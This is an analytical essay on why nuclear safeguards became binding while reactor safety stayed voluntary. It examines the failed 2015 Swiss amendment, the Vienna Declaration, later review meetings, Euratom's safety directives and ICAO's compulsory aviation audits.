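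The proposed Swiss amendment did not require any reactor to close, and the word "appropriate" allowed for cheaper solutions. But the parties would have had to agree afterwards on what the amendment required, so its opponents would have accepted a duty before knowing what it meant. The American fear of forced closures was therefore speculative but not unreasonable.

Reactor manufacturers also had a commercial interest in how the new duty would be interpreted. In a severe accident, Westinghouse's AP1000 is supposed to hold the molten core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a separate "core catcher" outside it. If the parties had later treated one method as the standard, the makers of the other would have been selling reactors that did not comply. Hibbs reports that the companies urged their governments to prevent this, but he says only that the lobbying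 may have influenced the governments' positions.

The last objection was that amending the treaty could hurt participation. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that some diplomats thought a more punishing convention might put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. A senior American official said that a long ratification process would distract the parties from seeking full participation. Others warned that some nuclear countries would not join a legally binding arrangement with specific requirements.

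The amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, however, so no state needed to leave the convention to escape it, and a split between the parties was more likely than a departure. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now the IAEA's Director General, chaired the negotiations and said that a "two tiered" system would be a clear loss. The Russian delegate, Grigory Berdennikov, counted the convention's preserved integrity among the main results for Russia (*Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, 2015). Yet two tiers might have been better than one if the amendment had raised standards for the states that ratified it without lowering them for the others.

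### Fifty-two votes and fifty-eight ratifications

Under the convention's rules, an amendment needs a two-thirds majority if the parties cannot reach consensus, and it takes effect only after three-quarters of them have ratified it. With 77 parties, Switzerland needed 52 votes and then 58 ratifications. Twenty parties could have blocked the amendment by not ratifying it, even if none had voted against it.

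Hibbs compares Switzerland's proposal with an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty on security against theft. The parties adopted that amendment in 2005 without much of the resistance that Switzerland met, but it did not enter into force until 2016. Nobody had ever amended the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

In April 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting at the regular review meeting agreed to call a special conference on Switzerland's proposal. Grossi's working group then met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015. Its members decided that the conference should also proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto, and they drafted a declaration as an alternative before the conference opened.

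The Swiss government could still have pressed for a vote. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, explained why it did not. The states willing to ratify either had no nuclear plants or, like France and most of the European Union, already had similar requirements in their own law. The United States, China and India could have declined to ratify, leaving many reactors outside the rules. His reasoning is convincing about the immediate effect on reactors, but he gives less weight to how neighbours and customers might later have used a ratified rule to press the countries that had refused it.

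### The Vienna Declaration

The one-day conference on 9 February 2015 unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration lists three principles to guide the parties "as appropriate" (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015). New plants are to be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and to avoid early radioactive releases or releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Governments are to reassess existing plants regularly throughout their lives and make timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". National rules are to take the IAEA's standards into account.

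Wanner noted that parts of the declaration were more specific than the Swiss amendment, notably on early and large radioactive releases. The declaration added less on old reactors, which were the subject of the dispute. The 1994 convention already required all "reasonably practicable" improvements, and the declaration mostly repeated that phrase and added regular reassessment. It also called for the parties' national reports to cover its principles, starting with the next review meeting, and it did not require ratification.

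The American envoy, Eliot Kang, called the declaration a political commitment to reinvigorate the convention's principles. France's nuclear regulator considered it a setback because it "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states". Both descriptions are accurate. In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union had pushed through compulsory safeguards despite doubts in West Germany and Italy. In 2015, Germany and Italy were among the countries asking for a stricter safety rule, while the United States and Russia worked to keep it out of the treaty.

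### The review meetings since 2015

Transparency improved first. After the 2017 review meeting, the reports of all the parties at the time, 78 countries and Euratom, became public. In 2014, only 36 countries and Euratom had published theirs, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017). Residents of a neighbouring country could now read what a government claimed about its reactors, but they still had no independent account to compare it with.

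The convention's tenth review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), eleven of the 98 parties did not attend, and thirteen submitted no report. Another eleven reported late, including China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Iran, which has a reactor at Bushehr, was still not a party.

The parties sent one another 5,481 written questions beforehand and received answers to all but 79. This exchange is probably the convention's best feature, but 33 parties asked nothing. Three parties did not respond to the questions they received, including Bangladesh, one of three countries building their first nuclear plants. The summary report "highly encouraged" fuller participation but mentioned no consequences for failing to participate.

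Discussion time was short. Seventy-nine parties presented their reports in seven groups that met on five days, so each had a little under half a day on average. Only twelve had put their reports on the IAEA's website before the meeting. The agency was to post the others 90 days afterwards, unless a government objected to publishing its own.

The parties also reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration, and the summary states that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the declaration's principles. Each government writes its own report, as Japan did in 2010.

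Ukraine's case showed that the convention depends on each country controlling its own plants. Ukraine told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the British government said that Russia's presence prevented Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Other parties disagreed about how to report on the plant, and the meeting left their statements to a separate report by its president. The parties meet again in April 2029.

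## Safety rules that did become binding: the European Union and civil aviation

Most of the European governments that backed Switzerland's failed amendment already had binding rules on reactor safety because they belonged to Euratom. Euratom is legally separate from the European Union (EU) but has the same members and institutions. The European Commission proposes and enforces its laws, ministers adopt them in the Council, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg settles disputes. Civil aviation has outside checks on a much larger scale. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has had a mandate to audit how every member state supervises its airlines.

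### Radiation limits with the force of law

The treaty that Euratom's six founders signed in 1957 requires the organisation to "establish uniform safety standards" to protect the health of workers and the public, and to ensure that states apply them. Article 30 defines the standards as maximum radiation doses, maximum levels of exposure and contamination, and principles for monitoring people's health. Article 33 obliges each government to write them into its own law. The Council adopted the first set in February 1959, a year before the IAEA's Board approved INFCIRC/18. It used directives, which oblige governments to reach a result but let them draft the national legislation.

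The figures came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body. After it revised its advice in 1977, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive (Euratom) of the Council* (1978) turned the new values into draft law that would bind nine European countries. The IAEA, the World Health Organization and two other bodies were using the same advice to prepare a non-binding joint recommendation for the rest of the world.

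The draft was detailed. For instance, a government could exempt a television set from compulsory reporting only if the set gave off no more than 5 microsieverts an hour at a distance of 5 centimetres. The current version, which the Council adopted in 2013, normally limits a worker to 20 millisieverts a year and a member of the public to 1. The Convention on Nuclear Safety refers only to the dose limits each country has set.

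Governments probably found dose limits easier to accept than rules on reactor design. A badge can measure a worker's dose, and an employer can usually meet the limit with shielding and shorter shifts, without rebuilding the plant.

The treaty also gave the Commission some direct powers. It may enter the stations that monitor radioactivity in air, water and soil and check that they work. In urgent cases it can order a government to prevent a breach of the standards. Governments must also send it their plans for disposing of radioactive waste, so that it can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. The Court ruled in 1988 that a government must send these plans before it authorises the disposal. The case concerned Cattenom, a French power station near the German and Luxembourg borders. But the Commission's opinion on such a plan is not binding, so France still had the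 final decision.

### How the Court extended Euratom's powers

The Euratom treaty has no chapter on power stations, and for decades governments assumed that reactor safety was their own responsibility. The question reached the Court because Euratom wanted to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety alongside its member states. An organisation that joins must declare which of the convention's subjects it has powers over. In December 1998 the Council approved a short list, covering radiation doses and information for the public and neighbouring countries about emergencies. The Commission thought the list left out most of Euratom's powers and sued.

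In the lawsuit, the Commission agreed with the Council that Euratom could not regulate the opening and operation of nuclear plants. But it argued that the risk from operating them still fell within Euratom's powers. The Council replied that those powers covered only the protection of the public.

In *Commission v Council* (2002), the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Communities mostly agreed with the Commission. They reasoned that nobody can protect people from harmful radiation without controlling its sources, and refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between public health and the safety of those sources. They held that Euratom could not license a reactor but could pass a law requiring every member state to have a licensing system. They also found that Euratom had powers over safety assessments, emergency plans and the siting of plants, though some of these were limited.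 For safety assessments, they relied on the Commission's power to make recommendations.

*Nuclear Engineering International*, a trade magazine, reported that the Court annulled part of the Council's declaration. Euratom's accession decision, the *Commission Decision of 16 November 1999*, was amended in April 2004. *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe*, a chapter in a book on international law, concludes that Euratom seems to have gained its power over nuclear safety through the Court's case law, without a separate basis in the treaty. European governments had agreed in 1957 to protect people's health, and 45 years later judges decided that this agreement gave Euratom some authority over how states regulate reactors. The governments never had to negotiate that authority at a conference, where any of them could have refused it.

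### The directives of 2009 and 2014

Governments still controlled how Euratom used its new power. In 2003 the Commission proposed common safety rules and wanted to check national regulators' work itself. Britain, Germany and several others opposed the plan, and the Council did not adopt it.

The directive the Council passed in 2009 required much less. It largely repeated the Convention on Nuclear Safety's requirements on laws, licensing and regulators, but made them EU law, which the Commission can enforce in court. Each state also had to assess its own system at least every ten years and invite foreign experts to review it.

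After Fukushima, the Council strengthened the directive. The 2014 version sets an objective for plants that receive their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. Their design must prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid radioactive releases that occur too early for emergency measures to work or are so large that the authorities could not limit protective measures in area or time. For older plants, the objective is a reference point for "reasonably practicable" improvements. The Vienna Declaration used similar wording six months later, but it is not legally binding.

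The 2014 directive also introduced topical peer reviews, held at least every six years. The national regulators choose one subject, each country assesses its own plants on it, and the other countries examine the result, with the Commission as an observer. Each country must publish the findings and follow them up. The first review, in 2017, dealt with the ageing of reactors and the second, in 2023, with fire protection. A government can decline an IAEA mission, but it must take part in these reviews. However, each review covers only one subject and starts from the country's own assessment, so it could miss a fault that the national regulator had overlooked.

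The Commission can take a government to the Court if it fails to pass the necessary laws, leaves its regulator under the control of an energy ministry or skips a review. If the government ignores the judgment, the Court can fine it. In 2019 the Court found Italy in breach of a related directive on radioactive waste for not sending the Commission its national programme. A missing document is easy to prove, but the Commission would find it much harder to show that a particular reactor had inadequate cooling. The directive leaves the national regulator to judge which improvements are reasonably practicable, and the Commission has no reactor safety inspectors of its own.

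The national regulator still issues the licence, inspects the plant and decides whether to shut it down. Euratom inspectors enter the same power stations, but they check the nuclear material for safeguards. Even among EU countries, which have a common court and decades of shared law, outsiders have far more authority to check nuclear material than to judge reactor safety.

### Compulsory audits in civil aviation

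ICAO, created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets standards for pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and much else. It does not supervise airlines. Each state certifies its own airlines, and other states rely on its judgement when those airlines fly to their airports.

By 1992 ICAO's members were concerned that some states could not do this job. According to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the organisation began auditing states in 1996, at first only those that volunteered. On 2 October 1998 its Assembly, which includes all members, made the audits compulsory from January 1999. The journalist Graham Warwick described them as ICAO's first "enforcement" powers, covering all 185 member states.

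The Assembly made this change by resolution instead of amending the Chicago Convention. An amendment would have needed ratification by dozens of parliaments, which would have taken time and let a group of states block the audits by not ratifying. However, a resolution has less legal weight than a treaty, and auditors still depend on each government to open its files.

ICAO's audits examine the state's ability to supervise aviation and don't certify individual aircraft. ICAO divides that ability into eight "critical elements", which include aviation law, operating regulations, qualified staff, licensing, surveillance of airlines and the resolution of safety problems. An auditor might ask whether the authority has enough trained inspectors, whether it checked an airline before certifying it, and what it did when an inspection found a fault. The state then submits a plan to correct its shortcomings.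 In the programme's first years, follow-up missions checked whether the state had carried out its plan.

The first audits covered only the licensing of personnel and the operation and airworthiness of aircraft. From 2005 ICAO extended them to the safety provisions in all the annexes to the convention. It carried out about 40 a year in the cycle that ended in 2010, and each member had to host at least one, according to ICAO's website. By comparison, Amano's original plan for reactors would have meant roughly 15 reviews a year. Since 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously and chosen where to send its teams based on risk. It completed its 1,000th audit or other monitoring activity in South Africa in March 2023.

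The audits became mandatory before their results became public. In 1998, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, members agreed that the audits should be used only for safety, so that nobody could exploit them for commercial gain. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to post the results on ICAO's public website. If auditors find that a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". This means that nobody can rely on the state to identify unsafe airlines, though any particular airline may still be safe.

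### How the United States and the EU restrict airlines

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its member states can bar one from their territory. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled international flight needs the permission of any country it flies over or lands in.

The United States began using this power systematically after a Colombian airliner crashed near New York in 1990. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards, not its own, as described in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. A small team typically spends a week in the country with a checklist based on the eight critical elements. If the authority fails on one, and talks do not resolve the problem, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. Its airlines may continue existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones or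 start selling seats jointly with American carriers.

This makes more sense as pressure than as protection for passengers, because the same weak authority supervises the flights that continue. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, whose airlines then could not add routes to the United States. The FAA sent experts several times to help, and Mexico regained Category 1 after more than two years, as AviTrader's *FAA reinstates Mexico's category 1 aviation safety rating* reported. The downgrade also hurt American airlines, which could not sell tickets under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights.

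The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* explains that the Commission can ban every airline certified in a country that proves unable to meet its oversight obligations, including airlines whose names it does not know. After the June 2026 update, the list fully banned 154 airlines: 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 from Russia, and six others on individual grounds, according to a Commission press release reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) reported the same totals in November.

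A banned airline loses customers as well as routes. In a survey of EU citizens published with the June update, only 8 per cent said they would still book with a listed airline, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The Commission also argues that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to stay off the list. That is plausible, but the effect can be slow, as with Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines came off the list in June 2026 after twenty years. Mexico moved much faster, probably because its airlines had far more to lose in the American market.

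The two programmes use the same ICAO standards but do not always agree. In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) put Suriname in Category 1, and two months later the EU banned all Surinamese airlines. Bangladesh was in Category 2 on the same list, but the EU has no general ban on Bangladeshi airlines. A state's access to a market can therefore depend on which government is judging it. The burden also falls unevenly, since 12 of the 16 countries under general EU bans are in Africa, and a government with a small market can do little to retaliate.

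### What reactor states lacked

The audits are hard to reconcile with the argument that sovereignty rules out compulsory safety checks. The six states that led the resistance to compulsory reactor reviews in 2011 all belonged to ICAO when its Assembly made the audits compulsory. They had accepted a kind of scrutiny for airlines that they later refused for reactors.

One difference is that aviation exposes other countries to danger more often than nuclear power does. Foreign aircraft land every day, carrying the host country's own citizens and flying over its cities. A reactor endangers neighbouring countries only if it has a severe accident, which had happened at two civil power stations before Fukushima. Governments therefore had reason to care about one another's airlines much more often than about one another's reactors.

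Those aircraft also need permission to enter other countries, which gives every government some leverage. Germany can refuse to let a Tanzanian airliner land, but it had no similar power over a foreign reactor that supplies electricity to the country where it stands. When Bangladesh did not answer the questions put to it at the nuclear review meeting of April 2026, the other parties had no similar permission to revoke. Countries that sold reactors and fuel did have some leverage, but they were competing for the same customers.

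The American programme may also have made ICAO's audits more attractive. The United States was already assessing foreign aviation authorities by 1992, and governments that would be assessed anyway had reason to prefer an assessment by an organisation they belonged to. No country assessed foreign nuclear regulators in this way. The audits were also cheaper to comply with, because a state can pass a law and hire inspectors without replacing its aircraft, whereas opponents of the Swiss amendment feared that it would force them to rebuild or close old reactors.

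Cost does not explain everything, because the IAEA could have audited regulators alone, as its invited team did in Japan in 2007. But no other government could penalise Japan for an unfavourable review.

Binding safety rules can work without a shared court. ICAO's audits do, because governments impose the consequences themselves. In Europe the Court mattered a great deal, since it found a power over reactor safety that governments had not knowingly granted. Members could not decline to ratify a directive they disliked, as states could with the Swiss amendment, and the common market helped keep them from leaving the EU.

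The EU could also withhold membership. When Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria wanted to join, the existing members insisted that they close their older Soviet-designed reactors. Lithuania shut both Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina, the second at the end of 2009, although they supplied most of its electricity. The EU helped pay for the closures. Russia, which was not a candidate, kept running Chernobyl-type reactors.

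## Which explanations of the split hold up

Lithuania agreed to close its Chernobyl-type reactors because the EU could refuse it membership. Airlines from badly supervised countries lose routes because other governments control access to their own airports. In both cases, outsiders could withhold something the country or its airlines wanted. But most explanations of why reactor safety stayed a national responsibility focus on reactor safety itself: accidents first hurt the country where they happen, safety is hard to measure, and old plants are expensive to rebuild.

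Seven explanations of the split recur in the history of the IAEA. A good one has to show why governments accepted compulsory inspection of nuclear material but refused it for reactor safety. It should also fit the safety rules that did become binding in Europe and in aviation.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Diversion threatens rivals, while an accident first harms the country that has it | Governments press for inspection wherever another country's failure would hurt them |
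| States accepted safeguards in return for technology and security | Binding checks appear where somebody can offer or withhold a benefit |
| Inspectors can count material but have to judge safety | Governments accept checks on what they can measure well and refuse the rest |
| An outside regulator would blur responsibility and liability | Governments refuse outside orders but tolerate outside inspectors |
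| Binding standards would close old plants | Owners of old plants resist most, and rules for new plants pass easily |
| A legal minimum is hard to raise later | Binding rules fall behind good practice |
| Governments act only after a shock | The agency gains power after crises, and more power after bigger ones |

### A rival's bomb and a neighbour's fallout

Fear of other countries' bombs explains a good deal about safeguards. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors in West Germany above all, and the two superpowers pushed the inspection article through together. This explanation also fits the reactor trade of the 1960s, in which suppliers brought in the agency's safeguards but not its safety standards.

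But the nuclear powers' own arsenals threatened their rivals far more than West German plutonium did, and no inspector counted them because those states would not accept mandatory safeguards, as *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* notes in Issues in Science and Technology. About a year before the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), but his offer to accept them excluded military plants. Fear led to compulsory inspection only where the governments that were afraid had power over the ones they feared.

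Neighbours of countries with nuclear power plants were in a weaker position. The few governments that told American auditors in the early 1990s that they wanted binding standards had no reactors themselves, but their neighbours did. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia later worried about Iran's plant at Bushehr. These governments had a direct interest in how their neighbours ran reactors, but no way to insist on inspection.

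The explanation also assumes that a government will look after its own reactors because its own people would suffer first. Governments believed this more consistently than they acted on it. The Soviet authorities knew about the faults in the Chernobyl design for years, and Japan declared itself compliant a year before the Fukushima accident. The belief still mattered because it let governments treat the safety of foreign reactors as another country's responsibility.

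### What governments got in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was openly a bargain, and the agency's budget became one too. Hibbs writes that the great majority of the agency's members belong to it mainly for technical cooperation, its programme of practical help. Soon after the treaty came into force, countries with and without advanced nuclear technology agreed to link growth in safeguards spending to growth in the fund for this help, a deal some participants thought cynical. Between 1970 and 1994 the safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million a year, and the fund from about $5 million to about $50 million.

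The deal came too late to explain why governments signed the treaty, but it may help to explain why they kept paying for inspectors. Historians disagree about how much such benefits mattered. *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024) discusses Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency and includes her reply. Roehrlich argues that the agency had to offer states tangible benefits to keep them under safeguards. Akira Kurosaki, one of the reviewers, objects that she does not show how important the help was in getting states to join and stay. He also asks whether the agency would have lost its standing if it had restricted states' access to technology. Roehrlich calls this a mostly academic question, because the Statute committed the agency to both sharing and control from the start. Her answer is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the benefits caused states to accept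 inspection.

Technical help probably did not persuade the largest industrial states to accept safeguards. West Germany, Japan and Italy needed little help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and their alliances and their say in the inspection rules mattered more to them. India had much more to gain from technical help, but no ally offered it a nuclear guarantee, and it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If states accepted safeguards in exchange for benefits, security mattered more than technical help.

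Exporting countries strengthened the link between trade and safeguards in 1992, when their association, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy notes two exceptions, one for existing contracts and one for cases involving operational safety, which Russia invoked in the late 1990s. So exporters were willing to make trade depend on a customer's safeguards, but safety entered their rules only as a reason to allow sales to customers without comprehensive safeguards.

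Supplier governments could have offered a similar exchange for safety. According to Fischer, nuclear safety made up about 8 per cent of the agency's technical cooperation just after the Three Mile Island accident, and more than a quarter by 1995. Western governments also paid for work on Soviet-designed reactors. None of this help required the recipients to accept compulsory inspection. Only the EU demanded something substantial in return. To join, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria had to commit to closing their oldest reactors by agreed dates, and all three did. Safety help was not exchanged for inspection because the governments that could have proposed this did not want compulsory inspection themselves, or did not want it enough to risk losing customers.

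### Counting plutonium and calculating meltdowns

Reactor safety can be put into numbers, which weakens the technical explanation for the split. That explanation, the most intuitive one, is that an inspector can weigh plutonium but has to form an opinion about whether a reactor is safe. In 1988 the agency's group of senior safety advisers, known as INSAG, set a target for existing power plants of no more than about one accident with severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the world's roughly 440 power reactors all just met that target, there would be about one such accident every 23 years.

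Nobody can tell whether a particular reactor meets this target by watching it run. A reactor that just meets the target has a 0.4 per cent chance of a core-damage accident in 40 years. If it were ten times more dangerous, the chance would be about 4 per cent. About 96 in 100 of these more dangerous reactors would therefore run for 40 years without a core-damage accident, leaving the same accident-free record as most reactors that meet the target.

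Even the combined record of all the world's reactors is inconclusive. By March 2011 power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and three power stations had suffered major core-damage accidents, not counting a few smaller incidents in which some fuel melted. If the reactors had exactly met the target, we would expect about one and a half major accidents, and the chance of three or more would have been about 18 per cent. The real rate may well have been worse than the target, but three accidents are too few to prove it.

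Engineers therefore have to calculate the risk. In a probabilistic safety assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply by the chance that each safety system fails in turn. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, each of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start one time in 50, and, for simplicity, the core melts whenever neither starts. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen together one time in 2,500, so the core melts once in 50,000 years, a fifth as often as the target allows.

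If one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both machines, such as bad fuel or a flooded basement, both fail about one time in 430, and the core melts about once in 8,600 years. The plant then misses the target, although only one assumption in the calculation has changed.

At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators. To include such a flood in a risk calculation, engineers have to estimate how often a very high wave will arrive, usually from a short historical record. They also have to think of the accident in advance. The operators at Chernobyl had deliberately switched off safety systems, which an analyst might have rated as almost impossible or left out. Hibbs notes that older designs have worse calculated probabilities, but that other factors may make up for this in practice. If a treaty had set a binding target for these probabilities, governments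 would have argued about the assumptions behind them, and a plant's owner would usually have known more about those assumptions than a foreign inspector.

Plutonium accounts were imprecise too. At a large reprocessing plant, a state could take enough plutonium for ten bombs and the yearly balance would probably not raise an alarm. Governments still accepted a binding duty to keep these accounts and let inspectors check them, so imprecision alone cannot explain why they refused a binding duty on reactor safety.

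Measurement errors in safeguards differ from omissions in reactor safety assessments. Inspectors can estimate their measurement error by weighing a known mass or sending duplicate samples to another laboratory, and they can reduce it with better instruments. If engineers leave an accident out of a safety assessment, repeating the calculation won't reveal the omission. A government under inspection can also dispute a safety estimate more easily than a weight.

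But this difference matters less than it seems, because safeguards also depend on judgement. Accurate scales would not have exposed Iraq's secret programme, which ran in buildings that inspectors did not visit. Before the agency assures governments that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, it now considers satellite images, trade records and environmental samples as well as accounts. When the accounts don't balance, the governments on its Board decide whether the gap is serious.

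Safety inspectors also don't have to enforce a limit on the probability of an accident. They can check whether the generators stand above the likely flood level, whether the walls are braced against earthquakes, and whether the regulator answers to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. From 1988 the IAEA arranged for foreign experts to review probabilistic assessments when governments asked, and Fischer counts 35 such reviews by mid-1995. Aviation auditors similarly judge whether a state has enough trained inspectors without measuring an aircraft's chance of crashing.

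Radiation limits are a useful comparison because they also rest on a model. Fischer explains that the main data come from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received high doses. Scientists assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold, but they have no experimental evidence for the effects of low doses. Euratom's governments made the limits law anyway. A worker's badge still shows whether an employer has kept to the limit, even if the harm at that dose is uncertain. Outsiders need a way to check compliance, and that doesn't require a scientifically certain standard.

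Counting nuclear material made safeguards easier to accept, mainly because it let governments restrict the inspectors. West Germany and Japan could agree to visits at fixed points, for a limited number of days, because inspectors could follow the material from those points. A safety fault could be in any pump or drawing, or in the operators' habits, so a safety inspector would have needed to see much more of the plant. Governments could still have limited the number of safety visits, as the agency's 1960 safety rules did.

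### Who answers for a reactor

Hibbs gives two reasons why governments resist international regulation of nuclear safety. One is that a multilateral body with regulatory powers might blur the principle that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for it. This is a real concern. If an international regulator had approved Fukushima Daiichi, Japan's government and the plant's operator could both have cited the approval to deflect blame.

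Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, raises other objections in the IAEA's essay collection *Nuclear Law* (2022). People who live near a plant will want a regulator who is accountable to their own politicians. A state is unlikely to give up authority over critical energy supplies. Regulators also have to adapt their methods to each country's laws and economy.

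These are good reasons not to have an international authority that licenses reactors, and nobody has created one. Even Euratom cannot license a plant. But the same reasons are much weaker grounds for refusing inspectors. Meserve himself thinks the IAEA should be able to inspect any plant whenever it sees fit and press for the problems it finds to be corrected, powers he compares to those of the Additional Protocol. ICAO's compulsory audits have left each state in charge of its own airlines. Amano's 2011 plan would also have let governments decide what to do about the reviewers' findings.

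Liability is an even weaker objection. The agency's 1960 rules let it require a state to take extra precautions without accepting liability for the results. The Vienna Convention on civil liability, adopted in 1963, makes a plant's operator liable for nuclear damage, so outside inspection would not have changed who paid. Fischer considers it an anomaly that the agency launched liability treaties long before it attempted one on reactor safety.

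### The cost of old reactors

Governments had a stronger material reason to resist a standard that might force them to close plants. Fischer reports that in the mid-1990s nuclear power supplied 83 per cent of electricity in Lithuania and more than 40 per cent in Slovakia, Bulgaria and Hungary. Armenia shut down its two reactors after a severe earthquake and later restarted one. By contrast, Germany, which was much richer and could replace the output more easily, decided soon after reunification to dismantle the older Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald.

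Concern about existing reactors also shaped the negotiations over safety rules. Governments kept the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety mild partly for the sake of countries with Soviet-designed reactors, and in 2015 the United States objected to a rule Switzerland proposed mainly because of how it would affect old plants. Safeguards don't raise this problem because they don't require anyone to rebuild a reactor.

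But cost cannot explain the earliest refusals. Few reactors were old in 1974, when the Board decided that its new safety codes would only be recommendations. Cost can't explain the defeat of Amano's plan either, since its reviewers would only have given advice, which would not have closed any plants. France supported the Swiss amendment even though its reactors were ageing. French owners were already paying for continual upgrades, which suggests that an extra international rule would have cost the most in countries whose regulators had required less.

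### Raising a legal minimum

Hibbs's other reason is that a minimum standard is hard to improve once it becomes legally binding. Experts drafting the safety convention raised the same objection in 1992. Fischer reports that they left out any reference to the agency's codes for fear of "petrification", because the codes would probably change many times.

Experience, including with safeguards, supports the claim that binding rules are hard to change. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments could not agree to make wider inspection compulsory, so the Additional Protocol is optional. By May 2023, 26 years after the Board approved the protocol, 135 of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified one, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Four other states had not concluded the basic safeguards agreement, which the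 treaty has required since 1970.

But the problem affects both fields, so it cannot explain why governments made only one binding. Lawyers can also get around it by writing treaties that oblige states to follow a standard that experts update separately. The model safeguards agreement of 1971 does this by requiring operators' measurements to meet the latest international standards or their equivalent. The IAEA revised its basic radiation standards in 1967, the early 1980s and 1994, mostly to keep up with scientific advice, and Euratom has updated its binding limits in a similar way. In 2011 Russia proposed obliging states to keep safety at or above the level of the IAEA's standards.

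Governments that accept such a rule give up some control over what they will have to do later, which was probably the real objection for many of them.

### Accidents and secret programmes

Rafael Grossi writes in the IAEA collection that governments built nuclear law largely in reaction to major events. Fischer similarly observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well and gave it a larger role when things went badly. The two accident conventions of 1986 took five months, though the Board had rejected the same idea a few years earlier. Hibbs writes that member states resisted major changes more effectively after the accidents in the United States and Japan, which he considers less traumatic than Chernobyl.

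Shocks explain when governments acted, but not what they agreed to. After the Gulf War and the crisis over North Korea, governments gave the IAEA new legal powers. After Chernobyl, they gave it more safety work and promised to notify one another of accidents. After Fukushima, they adopted a voluntary plan. China's 1964 nuclear test helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's supporters were mainly trying to prevent bombs that had not yet been built.

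Historians disagree about how much Chernobyl changed. In the roundtable by Rentetzi and colleagues, Toshihiro Higuchi concludes that the accident "hardly changed" the agency's role in nuclear safety. He asks why the agency became more active against the spread of weapons but remained passive on safety. Roehrlich replies that accidents and conflicts drove change in both fields, that Chernobyl did give the agency a new role, and that the agency was only as strong as its member states allowed. She argues that the agency knew before the late 1990s that its safeguards were weak, but lacked the political support to strengthen them.

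Roehrlich and Higuchi disagree partly about what counts as a role for the agency. Fischer records that its operational safety missions increased from one in 1983 to eleven in 1989, which supports Roehrlich. But the agency still needed an invitation for every mission, so Higuchi is right about its authority. Neither explains why member states wanted stronger inspectors for safeguards but only more visits for reactor safety.

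### Interest and leverage

Wherever compulsory outside checks took hold, some governments feared the consequences of a failure in another country, and they or an institution they belonged to could penalize countries that refused. The superpowers could press their allies and customers to accept safeguards. Countries with busy airports could keep foreign airlines out. EU members shared a court and a market, and could set terms for countries that wanted to join.

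In reactor safety, the countries that feared an accident, such as neighbouring Turkey and Austria, usually had little leverage over the countries that ran the reactors. Countries that exported reactors had leverage, but they competed for orders, and several, including the United States and Russia, did not want outsiders judging their own plants. Security concerns and trade leverage were therefore probably both necessary to make safeguards binding, but the promise of civilian technology may not have been.

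Because nuclear material can be counted, safeguards inspections could be more limited and their findings were harder to dispute, which helped make them binding. Compulsory inspection does not depend on counting, though, since aviation has compulsory audits that rely heavily on judgement. High costs were a serious obstacle to strict standards for old reactors, but not to compulsory reviews. Concern about national responsibility ruled out an international licensing authority and gave governments a respectable argument against much weaker proposals. The difficulty of changing a treaty explains the split least, because it applied to safeguards as well.

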